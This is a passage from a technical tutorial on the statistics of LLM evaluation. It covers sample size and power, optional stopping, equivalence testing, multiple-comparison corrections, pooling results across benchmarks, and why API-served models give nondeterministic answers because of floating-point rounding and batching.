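*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests dividing the number of questions available by the number required. Here the ratio is 200/970, or 0.21, so the benchmark is about a fifth of the required size. If the questions came in related groups, the benchmark would have to be even larger.

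The target of 2.7 points should not come from the first study's result, which may be too high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, not the difference one hopes to report. The variances can come from earlier data or a pilot study. For single runs, the sum in brackets is close to the share of questions on which the prompts disagree (24 out of 200, or 0.12, in run 1). A variance estimate from a 30-question pilot can easily be off by a quarter, so adding a margin is wise.

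### More questions or more runs?

If new questions are free to obtain, adding questions is a better use of replies than adding runs. In the table, one run on 1,290 questions detects the same gain as five runs on 970, with about a quarter of the replies. Miller's second case uses ten runs on 198 questions, or 1,980 replies per model, to detect a difference of 7.6 points. One run on 1,980 different questions would take the same number of replies and detect a difference of 4.2 points.

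New questions are often expensive, however. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs:

K = √[ (σ_A² + σ_B²) / ω² × (cost of a new question / cost of one reply from each prompt) ]

If a question costs 100 times as much as a pair of replies, this gives about seven runs for the running example and 17 for Miller's second case, where run-to-run variance is relatively larger.

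When the benchmark is fixed, extra runs are the only way to add data, and how much they help varies greatly. For prompts A and B, the smallest detectable gain would still be 5.7 points even with unlimited runs. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the standard error from question sampling was only about a sixth as large as the standard error from run-to-run variation. Averaging 36 answers per question would therefore reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per question.

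A researcher can also use the budget to test more wordings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied this choice with 200 questions from MMLU. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the resulting plan was to add questions first, then new wordings once all 200 questions were in use.

Questions don't all need the same number of runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a short pilot followed by more repeats for the questions whose scores vary most. However, an unstable question may give the same result throughout the pilot and so get no further runs. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, repeat only some tasks and use the agreement between repeats to narrow the confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their intervals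 were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, with both methods using 1,100 outputs per configuration.

A claim about one exact set of questions requires a different calculation, which uses only the spread between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a run's score was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. These numbers apply only to those 500 tasks. For prompts A and B, detecting a one-point gain on the same 200 questions would take about 15 runs each, but detecting it on questions of this kind in general would take about 7,100 questions with five runs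 each.

### Why weak studies exaggerate gains

A study with low power misses many real gains and exaggerates those it finds. With a standard error of 2.1 points, a measured gain must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2.7 points, every significant result in B's favour overestimates it.

| True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average measured gain when B is significantly better |
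|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 8% | 5.1 points |
| 2.7 points | 25% | 5.4 points |
| 5.9 points | 80% | 6.7 points |

With a true gain of one point, about one in ten significant results would favour prompt A. With 970 questions and a true gain of 2.7 points, the average significant gain would be 3.0 points. If researchers publish only significant results, a set of small studies can make a prompting method look twice as good as it is.

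The 25% in the table assumes that the true gain is 2.7 points. Measuring a gain of 2.7 points in the finished study would not justify reporting 25% as the study's power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against this kind of post-hoc power calculation, which only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.20 to about 25%.

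Card and colleagues also carried out an early audit of power in language research, covering claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Few of the papers had tested for significance, so Card and colleagues predicted how often the models would agree and how large each gain would be. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had at least 80% power. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test examples, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points, but the smallest detectable gain was 1.62. Claimed gains on QNLI, which has 5,463 examples, averaged 1.31 points, which is above the 0.55 needed for detection.

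Later audits found similar problems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined benchmarks on which another language model grades the answers. Anand recovered 17 improvements from papers using MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, and all were smaller than the benchmark's detectable difference of 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The median improvement was 0.17 points. The threshold is lenient in that it uses 1.96 standard errors, which gives only 50% power to detect a true difference of that size. But Anand measured it with a generic grading rubric and a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, which probably made it too high. Only about a fifth of the papers in the wider audit said whether they had repeated the evaluation.

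Rare failures are especially hard to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts. The power to detect a halving of that rate ranged from 14.9% to 59.3% across eight safety test suites. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model in an unpaired, two-sided test, though pairing could lower that number. Benchmark makers can help by publishing detectable differences, as *MedHELM* (2025) does for its medical datasets, where they range from 0.008 to 0.087.

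### Adding runs until the result is significant

After a disappointing p-value, it is tempting to add a run, test again and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. Suppose two prompts are equally good on a fixed set of questions, and a researcher tests all the replies collected so far after each run. Every test is another chance of a false positive:

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
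| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

Someone who kept adding runs and retesting without limit would eventually get a significant result by chance. The false-positive rate rises less with a question-level test, because new runs on the same questions leave the question-sampling error unchanged.

An ordinary test becomes invalid when the results influence the decision to stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that API evaluations often end early because of budget limits, withdrawn models or interim results. The test remains valid if a provider happens to withdraw a model halfway through, but not if the researcher stops because prompt B has just started scoring higher.

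The simplest remedy is to fix the questions, the number of runs and the test beforehand, and to test once. A researcher who wants to be able to stop early can plan several tests with stricter thresholds. Under the O'Brien–Fleming scheme with five equally spaced tests, the p-value must be below about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041 at the successive tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and marked the results from early stopping.

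Other sequential tests allow a check after every question. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains one kind in terms of betting. Whenever only one of two prompts answers a question correctly, a researcher bets a quarter of their imaginary money at even odds that it was prompt B. The money grows by 25% if it was B and shrinks by 25% if it was A. If the prompts are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop and declare B better once the money reaches that level, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

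In run 1, B won 15 disagreements and lost 9, which would multiply the money by only 2.1. With 9 losses, B would need 26 wins to multiply it by 20. A one-sided test with a fixed number of disagreements would need only 19 wins, so being able to stop at any time requires 7 more.

Sequential tests save the most evaluation when the gap is large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied one to 395 models on MMLU and identified the top three with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Among only the 20 highest-scoring models, it needed 31%. Comparing two similar prompts is more like the second case. The data added at each step also limit what a sequential test can show. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) describes a test that adds complete runs on a fixed benchmark, so its conclusions apply only to those questions.

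Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the gain, since the study ends when the measured gain is unusually high. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes stopping once the estimate is precise enough instead. This largely avoids the exaggeration, because the width of an interval depends little on which prompt is ahead. The method still requires a random order of questions and a model that stays the same throughout the study.

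### Showing that two prompts are practically equal

The p-value of 0.20 cannot show that prompts A and B are practically equal, but an equivalence test could. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, such as two points.

The usual method is TOST (two one-sided tests). One test checks that the true gain is above −2 points, and the other checks that it is below +2. With a 5% error rate for each test, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. For prompts A and B, the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.2 points, so TOST fails.

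The narrowest margin these data support is 6.2 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, gives this kind of figure instead of choosing a margin, so readers can decide whether the bound is tight enough for their purposes.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With five runs per prompt and no true difference, the running example would need about 1,930 questions for an 80% chance of passing at a two-point margin, and more if there were a small true difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of required sizes for comparing a compressed model with its original, but the sizes are too low. They are calculated with 0.84 for z_β, which gives only 60% power because both one-sided tests have to succeed. The correct value is 1.28, which raises the number of questions by about 39%.

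Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none included a numerical margin. In 1,398 comparisons involving older community-made models, 4.9% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin and 26.5% showed a significant difference. About 69% did neither, so most of the evaluations were too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

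*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested equivalence on 635 rules with a margin of five points. Its system, built on GPT-5.3-chat, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 at that margin but to Opus 4.6 only at seven points, so the paper reports near-parity with Opus 4.6. Each configuration ran only once, at temperature 0, so the intervals may not show how much the results vary between runs.

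A statistically significant difference can also pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Four models showed significant differences between the languages on McNemar tests, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin. The model with the 4.8-point difference would have failed with a three-point margin.

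## What correction is needed for many comparisons and several benchmarks?

Papers on prompting usually make many comparisons. A typical study might compare four methods with a baseline on six benchmarks, using three models, which makes 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 tests. If no method helps and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷², or about 97.5%. Such a study produces 3.6 false positives on average, which the paper may report as real gains. Researchers can reduce this risk by making each test stricter, or by combining benchmarks so that there are fewer tests.

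### Three corrections for five p-values

Take a smaller case with five comparisons, whose p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20. Without any correction, the first four are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, m. With five tests the threshold is 0.01, and only the p-value of 0.001 passes. With 72 tests the threshold is about 0.0007. The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of 72 tests has a 0.05/72 chance of a false positive, the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

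Holm's method starts at the same threshold but raises it after each significant result. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.05/(m − i + 1), and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Here 0.001 passes at 0.05/5, 0.012 passes at 0.05/4 and 0.014 passes at 0.05/3. The next value, 0.03, fails at 0.05/2, so the procedure ends with three significant results.

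The Benjamini–Hochberg method also sorts the p-values, but compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all smaller ones.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass |
| 0.012 | 0.01, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.02, pass |
| 0.014 | 0.01, fail | 0.0167, pass | 0.03, pass |
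| 0.03 | 0.01, fail | 0.025, fail | 0.04, pass |
| 0.20 | 0.01, fail | not reached | 0.05, fail |
| Significant results | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the significant results.

Holm is never worse than Bonferroni, because none of its thresholds is below 0.05/m and its guarantee is just as strong. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method reaches the first of these in the sorted list, at least k tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires one of the k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals. If a researcher reports 99% intervals for five gains, there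 is at least a 95% chance that all five contain the true values.

Many papers print adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the five sorted p-values by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The second value becomes 0.048, and the third, which would be 0.042, is raised to 0.048 as well. Such ties are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, reports three comparisons with an identical adjusted p-value of 0.065. It advises treating these values as a corrected threshold rather than a precise measure of each comparison.

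The choice of correction method can determine whether a result counts as significant. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ran one test on each of six models and got p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.19, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.72. After adjustment, the 0.011 becomes 0.033 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.055 under Holm. The paper treats this result as significant but notes that it is borderline under Holm.

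Controlling the false discovery rate suits long lists in which a few errors do little harm. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, altered models' internal activations to make them write more metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm. They ran exact McNemar tests on 408 comparisons between altered and unaltered models and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to them all together. This left 233 significant gains and 6 significant losses. At the usual 5% rate, up to about 12 of these 239 results would be false on average. That rate applies only to the list as a whole, so all six losses could be false.

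*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the corrections on datasets with known, planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much lower share of its findings were real. The paper attributes this to the looser error rate. A large drop could also mean that the original p-values were too small, since most findings should be real at a 5% false discovery rate.

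Stricter thresholds reduce power. With 72 tests, Bonferroni raises the threshold for a significant gain from 1.96 to 3.39 standard errors. On the running example's 200 questions with five runs, this raises the smallest detectable gain from 5.9 to 9.0 points. Detecting a gain of 2.7 points would take about 2,200 questions instead of 970. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that Bonferroni multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11, and Holm never requires more questions than Bonferroni.

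Most published examples of these corrections come from studies that compare something other than prompts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) is an exception. It compares a plain instruction to summarise eight abstracts about yeast with six other prompts, some of which repeated sentences from the abstract, across six models. Jaaouine and King ran Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction and computed uncorrected bootstrap intervals. Every result that was significant by the Wilcoxon test also had a bootstrap interval that excluded zero, but 30% of the significant results were significant only by the bootstrap.

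Jaaouine and King conclude that the corrected tests prevented overstatement, and they discuss only results that passed both the interval check and the corrected test. The correction may not account for the whole 30%, because the intervals were for the median difference, while the Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of all the differences. Neither method accounts for the 48 pairs in each comparison coming from only eight abstracts.

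### Tests that share data

The 97.5% figure is for independent tests, but the tests in a grid share data. On each benchmark and model, all four methods are compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline run makes all four look better.

Suppose the baseline and the four methods are equally good and their scores vary equally. Any two of the four measured gains then have a correlation of 0.5, because both subtract the same baseline score. The chance of at least one false positive is about 16%, compared with 19% for independent tests. The average number of false positives is 0.2 in both cases, but with correlated tests they tend to occur in the same studies, so more studies have none and some have several.

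Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between the comparisons, but they can be stricter than necessary. Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several treatments with one control, so it accounts for the shared baseline. Switching to it would hardly matter here, because with four methods and a large sample it requires a gain of 2.44 standard errors, compared with 2.50 under Bonferroni.

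The loss is greater when many tests nearly repeat one another. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning that a model does not write down, repeated an analysis with 63 different weightings of its score. On GSM8K, 84% to 91% of these tests were significant without correction. Holm lowered the range to 65% to 84%, and Benjamini–Hochberg did not change it. Arawjo also criticises applying Bonferroni to strongly dependent comparisons. In one of his examples, a developer chooses among eight models and five prompts using 30 questions. Comparing all 40 combinations in pairs would take 780 tests on the same questions.

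The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only for independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests and 4.86 for 72. Of the five p-values above, only 0.001 would pass this version.

### Which tests belong to one family?

A correction needs a value of m, so the researcher has to decide which tests form a family. The grid of 72 can be divided in several ways. The last column shows the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the grid, if the tests are independent and no method helps.

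| Family | Tests per family | Bonferroni threshold | Chance of a false positive in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 72 | 0.0007 | 5% |
| All tests on one model | 24 | 0.0021 | 14% |
| All tests of one method | 18 | 0.0028 | 18% |
| All tests on one benchmark | 12 | 0.0042 | 26% |
| One method on one model | 6 | 0.0083 | 45% |
| Each test alone | 1 | 0.05 | 97.5% |

Opponents of correcting across broad families of tests argue that the evidence for one prompt on GSM8K cannot depend on whether the researcher also tested another prompt on GPQA. If it did, two researchers with identical GSM8K data could reach opposite conclusions because one of them had run more tests. They also argue that the principle has no natural limit, since a researcher could be asked to correct for every test in a paper, a career or a whole field, until no study could detect a difference. Each stricter threshold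 makes researchers more likely to miss a useful method.

Defenders of correction reply that researchers and readers choose what to notice after seeing the results. A paper with 72 tests will feature its successes in the abstract, and the ordinary p-value does not account for that choice. *evalci* takes this view. It compared nine models on MMLU and focused mainly on the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking, but it corrected for all 36 possible pairs. It lists ignoring comparisons that were run but not reported as a common error.

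Both sides have a point, and the paper's claim can usually settle which tests to correct together. If the researcher would announce success when any one of the 72 tests is significant, all 72 belong in one family. If the results for each model guide a separate decision by different users, a family for each model is reasonable. A claim that method B beats the baseline on all six benchmarks needs no correction, since all six results must be significant and every extra test makes a false claim less likely. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups its tests by claim. Its main family has 16 tests, of which seven were significant before correction and six after. The test that lost significance was a control in which the researchers expected no effect.

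The choice of test family is only credible if the researcher makes it before seeing the p-values. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* declares two possible families in advance, one for neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard and one for all pairs. With nine models, the first would contain 8 tests and the second 36.

The composition of a family can matter as much as its size. Holm's multipliers count up from the largest p-value, so adding tests with tiny p-values doesn't raise the adjusted p-values of the other tests. If the three non-significant pairs in *evalci* had the three largest p-values of all 36, Holm would have given them the same adjusted p-value of 0.065 in a family of eight. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, adding tests with tiny p-values can make weaker results significant. Suppose five comparisons have p-values of 0.04, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The first misses its threshold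 of 0.01. After adding 20 comparisons that are certain to succeed, such as tests against a nonsensical prompt, 0.04 is the 21st of 25 p-values. Its threshold rises to 0.042, and it passes.

The family of comparisons behind a published correction can be hard to follow. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a new way of choosing tokens with seven existing ones and sets a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/63, or about 0.0008. The 63 comes from seven existing methods, three temperatures and three models, and does not count the paper's three datasets. The results table averages over temperatures and contains 56 p-values, 23 of them below 0.05. The smallest printed value is 0.001, so none meets the threshold as printed, although the paper says that a few comparisons remain significant. Rounding may explain this, since seven values are printed as 0.001 and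 some of them could have been below 0.0008 before rounding.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 11 of the 56 would be significant, but the table doesn't show which method did better in each comparison. On one text-writing task with a Llama model, the p-value against top-k, a rival method, is 0.001, but top-k had the better average score for resemblance to human text (25.1 against 19.7). Some of the significant results may therefore be losses.

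In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to training with random rewards. They applied the Holm correction within seven families of 10 to 150 tests each. They also reported a correction over all 290 tests, so a reader who rejects their grouping can use the stricter result.

### When the smallest possible p-value is too large

With too few pairs, the sign-flip test cannot meet a strict significance threshold, whatever the data. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs for n pairs, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/2ⁿ, even when every pair favours the same method.

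| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests Bonferroni or Holm can allow for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 102 |

The last column is the largest family in which such a p-value could be the first to pass. A sign-flip test on five paired runs cannot be significant, even as a single test. Meeting a threshold of 0.0007 requires at least twelve pairs. Pairing unrelated runs does not remove this limit.

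Meng and colleagues ran a family of six tests on eight paired seeds. Four of the tests gave a p-value of 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight pairs, which the Holm correction raised to 0.047. With a seventh test in the family, the lowest possible adjusted value would have been 0.055, so no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

One family of tests in the study by Mao and colleagues appears to have too many comparisons for its number of seeds. It contains 32 comparisons of additional models, with at most eight random-reward seeds per condition. Holm's first threshold is therefore 0.0016, well below 0.0078, the smallest p-value possible with eight seeds. If the tests were run as the paper describes, none of these comparisons could have been significant, so non-significant results would not be evidence about whether the models differ.

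Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict because its threshold rises with the number of significant results. With eight pairs and 72 tests, 12 tests would have to reach the minimum possible p-value of 0.0078 for any to pass. With ten pairs, three tests at the minimum would be enough, but with five pairs none could pass even if all 72 reached it.

The exact McNemar test has the same minimum p-value, where n is the number of questions on which two prompts disagree. In run 1 of the running example, prompts A and B disagreed on 24 questions. A split of 18 to 6 would be significant in a single test, but a threshold of 0.0007 would require at least 21 to 3. Rare outcomes can leave too few disagreements for even a single test to reach significance. When Liu and colleagues tried to increase sarcasm in one model's English output, only two of 500 outputs were sarcastic before the change and two after. At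 most four outputs can have changed, so the p-value could not be below 0.125.

Simulated permutation tests also have a minimum p-value, but it is easy to lower by drawing more random patterns of signs. With m patterns, the minimum is 1/(m + 1). For 1,000 patterns, that is just under 0.001, which is too large to pass a threshold of 0.0007. The researcher needs at least 1,439 patterns for a pass to be possible, and many more to estimate a p-value that small with any accuracy.

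### What no correction repairs

These corrections all start from a list of valid p-values. They cannot account for tests missing from the list or for choices the researcher made based on the results.

The usual case is tuning a prompt on the test questions. Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of method B, tries each on the same 200 questions, and reports the best. Assume all ten are exactly as good as prompt A, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2.1 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the others. On average, the best of the ten will appear to beat A by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the 2.7 points in the running example. It will look significantly better than A in about 14% of studies, compared with 2.5% for a wording chosen in advance. With 50 wordings, the best would appear to beat A by about 3.4 points on average.

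If the researcher reports all ten tests, Holm's correction controls the false-positive rate, but the reported gain for the best wording is still too high. Often there is no definite number of tests to correct for. For example, a researcher may read the model's mistakes, rewrite the prompt to prevent them and try again. Each rewrite then depends on earlier results, and the prompt has been fitted to those questions.

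Reporting the best of several seeds causes the same problem. Mao and colleagues plot the highest final score among the runs in each condition, with up to four runs under correct rewards and eight under random ones. They warn that this maximum depends on the number of seeds and does not estimate average performance. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight runs is typically 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four is 1.0 above it, which favors the condition with more runs.

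Dropping benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a method has no effect on six benchmarks, and its measured gain on each has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the researcher leaves out the two worst results, perhaps after finding some fault in those benchmarks, the average gain on the other four will be about one point. Correcting for four tests instead of six does not remove this false gain. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* notes that its own corrections cover only the tests it reports.

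The best way to correct for tuning is to hold out a set of questions until the prompt is final. The researcher can try any number of wordings on the development questions, then test the chosen one once on the held-out set. The earlier selection does not bias the gain measured there. If questions are scarce, though, this makes the final comparison less precise. Holding out half of the 200 questions would raise its standard error from 2.1 to 3.0 points.

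Many benchmarks come with a separate training set, which avoids that drawback. Cai and colleagues used a fifth of the training questions to choose settings for the rival methods, then scored all the methods on the test questions. Liu and colleagues used one set of data to compute their changes to the models, a separate set to choose where to apply them, and a third for the final scores. Meng and colleagues tuned on 3,000 training questions per task and set the evaluation questions aside before choosing between methods. They also allowed every method the same six combinations of settings. A comparison of prompts needs a similar rule, because a researcher who rewrites the new prompt 30 times and leaves the baseline alone is partly measuring the extra effort spent on the new prompt.

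Held-out questions lose their value with repeated use. If a researcher revises the prompt after a disappointing result and tests it on the same questions again, those questions have become development questions.

Preregistration deals with missing benchmarks and changing families. Before collecting results, the researcher files a dated plan that names the wordings, models, benchmarks, number of runs, main test, family and reasons for excluding data. The researcher can still add analyses, but readers can see that they came later. Mao and colleagues report that they specified one family of six tests before the relevant runs, but chose the analyses in their 290 tests after inspecting the results. They state that the correction does not account for their earlier choices of method and hypothesis, which included a preliminary search over 1,224 training runs.

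### One claim from several benchmarks

Readers of a 72-test grid often want to know just one thing, such as whether method B is better overall. Testing that directly can be more powerful than correcting many separate tests. Suppose B's gains over A on six benchmarks are 4.0, 3.8, 3.5, 2.7, −0.5 and −2.1 points, each with a standard error of 2.1. None of these gains is significant by itself, even without a correction.

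The average gain is 1.9 points. If the benchmarks contain different questions, its standard error is 2.1/√6, or 0.86, which gives a p-value of 0.03 and an interval from 0.2 to 3.6 points. This is fairly good evidence that B is better on average across these six benchmarks. The average counts each benchmark equally, whereas pooling all the questions would let the largest benchmark dominate. In a pool of GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, GSM8K would supply 87% of the questions.

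Making a claim about tasks in general requires treating the benchmarks as a sample of tasks. The six gains have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is 1.05. With only six values, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.13 and an interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points. The evidence is weaker because B did worse on two benchmarks, and another six might include more like them. Even this interval assumes that the six benchmarks are typical of tasks in general.

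In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), Janez Demšar doubts that scores from different datasets are comparable enough to average, since a two-point gain may be trivial on one benchmark and impressive on another. To compare two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using one difference per dataset. In the example, this test gives a p-value of 0.16. The lowest possible p-value with six benchmarks is 0.031, so B would have to win on all six to be significant. If Holm's correction is also applied across four methods, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0125, which requires at least eight benchmarks.

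Demšar recommends the Friedman test for comparing several methods across benchmarks. The researcher ranks the methods on each benchmark, averages each method's ranks, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, follow-up tests compare individual methods. With a baseline and four other methods on six benchmarks, a Bonferroni-type follow-up finds a method significantly better than the baseline only if its average rank is at least 2.28 places better. Even a method that ranked first on every benchmark would meet this threshold only if the baseline's average rank was about 3.3 or worse. Counting each of the three models separately would turn six benchmarks into 18 rows, but the rows would not be independent, because the models answer the same questions.

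*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many benchmarks show a gain. Counting the significant results can overstate this number because some may be false positives. The paper's methods give an estimate that exceeds the true number in at most 5% of studies. The version that is valid under any dependence between the benchmarks' results is equivalent to counting those that pass Holm's correction, using one-sided p-values so that only gains count. In the example, that count is zero.

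If the benchmarks are independent, the researcher can use a more powerful version. To show a gain on at least u benchmarks, the researcher removes the u − 1 smallest p-values and uses Fisher's method to test whether the rest are jointly too small to be due to chance. The resulting p-values are 0.011 for at least one benchmark, 0.043 for at least two and 0.15 for at least three. The researcher can therefore claim a gain on at least two of the six benchmarks, but cannot say which ones.

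A multilevel model estimates the average gain and the variation between benchmarks together:

measured gain on benchmark j = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

Here μ is the average gain over benchmarks of this kind, uⱼ is the true gain on benchmark j minus that average, and eⱼ is the measurement error. The measured gains have a variance of 6.6, of which measurement error explains 2.1², or 4.4. The remaining 2.2 is the estimated variance of the true gains, so their standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

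The model then moves each measured gain towards the average of 1.9 points, because extreme results are partly luck. About a third of the variance reflects real differences between benchmarks, so each gain keeps about a third of its distance from the average. The best result falls from 4.0 to 2.6 points, and the worst rises from −2.1 to 0.6. This reduces the exaggeration from singling out the best benchmark, but it cannot recover results from benchmarks that the researcher left out.

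Six benchmarks give only a rough estimate of the variation between them, so the model's predictions are wide. The true gain on a new benchmark of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 7 points. Someone who plans to use method B on a new task would learn more from that range than from the p-value of 0.03 for the average.

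## Why do identical requests to an API-served model give different answers?

Many of the calculations so far estimate run-to-run variance from repeated answers to the same questions. Researchers usually cannot reproduce those answers from an API-served model by fixing a seed, and identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature 0.

Two separate mechanisms cause the differences. Token sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and numerical variation slightly changes those probabilities from one request to the next. A seed controls only the random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list causes of numerical variation, such as the mix of requests on a server, and note that a seed usually cannot remove this variation when a provider runs the model.

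### How rounding changes an answer

Before choosing a token, a model computes a score for every candidate and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Each score comes from sums with many terms. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of addition can change the result.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The score for the token "know" is the sum of 10 and four terms of 0.04, and the score for "have" is 10.1. If the computer starts from 10, the first addition gives 10.04, which rounds to 10.0. The same happens with the other three terms, so the total stays at 10.0 and "have" has the higher score. If the computer adds the small terms first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2, so "know" has the higher score.

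Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a total of exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

They also show where two replies to one question split. In one reply, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A change of about 0.125 in the gap between the two tokens' scores explains the difference, and that is a single BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32. Greedy decoding picked the more probable token each time. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the replies then followed different chains of reasoning.

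In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

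### Why other users' requests matter

A server processes many requests together in a batch to make better use of its processors. The fastest way to organise the sums depends on the size of the batch. With a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. If the batch is too small to keep all the cores busy this way, the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

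A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever the size of its batch. Most serving software lacks this property. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so their traffic can change an answer even at temperature 0, although their text does not enter the reply.

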